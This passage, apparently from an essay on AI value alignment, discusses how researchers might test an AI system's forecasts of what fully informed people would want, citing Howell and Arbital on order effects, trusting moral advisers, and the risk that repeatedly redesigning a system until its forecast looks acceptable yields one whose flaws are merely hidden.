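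Researchers could also give people the same facts in a different order. If the order permanently affected their conclusions, there might be no single ideal verdict to predict. To test whether a system can learn the effects of an experience without having it, they could record its forecast of what people will want after becoming parents, for example, and check it a few years later. They could also see whether all the models that had passed every test so far agreed about the ideal Ana. Agreement would give us some reason to trust the forecast, particularly if the models rested on very different assumptions. In the invented example the models disagree, so the evidence isn't good enough to advise her.

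Howell points out that we trust many experts without checking their records ourselves. We can also test a moral adviser on questions we can judge and then rely on the adviser about others, which is reasonable when the other questions are similar. But scientists usually have colleagues who can check what we can't, whereas nobody can check forecasts of what fully idealized people would want. The questions on which we most want help may also be those where ideal reflection would take people furthest from their present views.

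We could instead look at a forecast and ask whether it seems morally acceptable. If a system predicted that fully informed people would happily let a machine turn them into paperclips, we would rightly suspect a fault. But this method is risky when the forecast is merely surprising. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which ancient Greeks build such a system and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle in its results. They might reject the forecast only because it reflected more wisdom than they had. But if they refused to look at the results, they might miss a real error and destroy their world.

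One suggestion is to let a single person see the forecast and say only whether to go ahead. This would stop the builders from adjusting it to suit themselves, but the person would still have to judge it by present standards. Redesigning the system until its answer looked acceptable would not help much either, because according to Arbital, the answer that finally passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".
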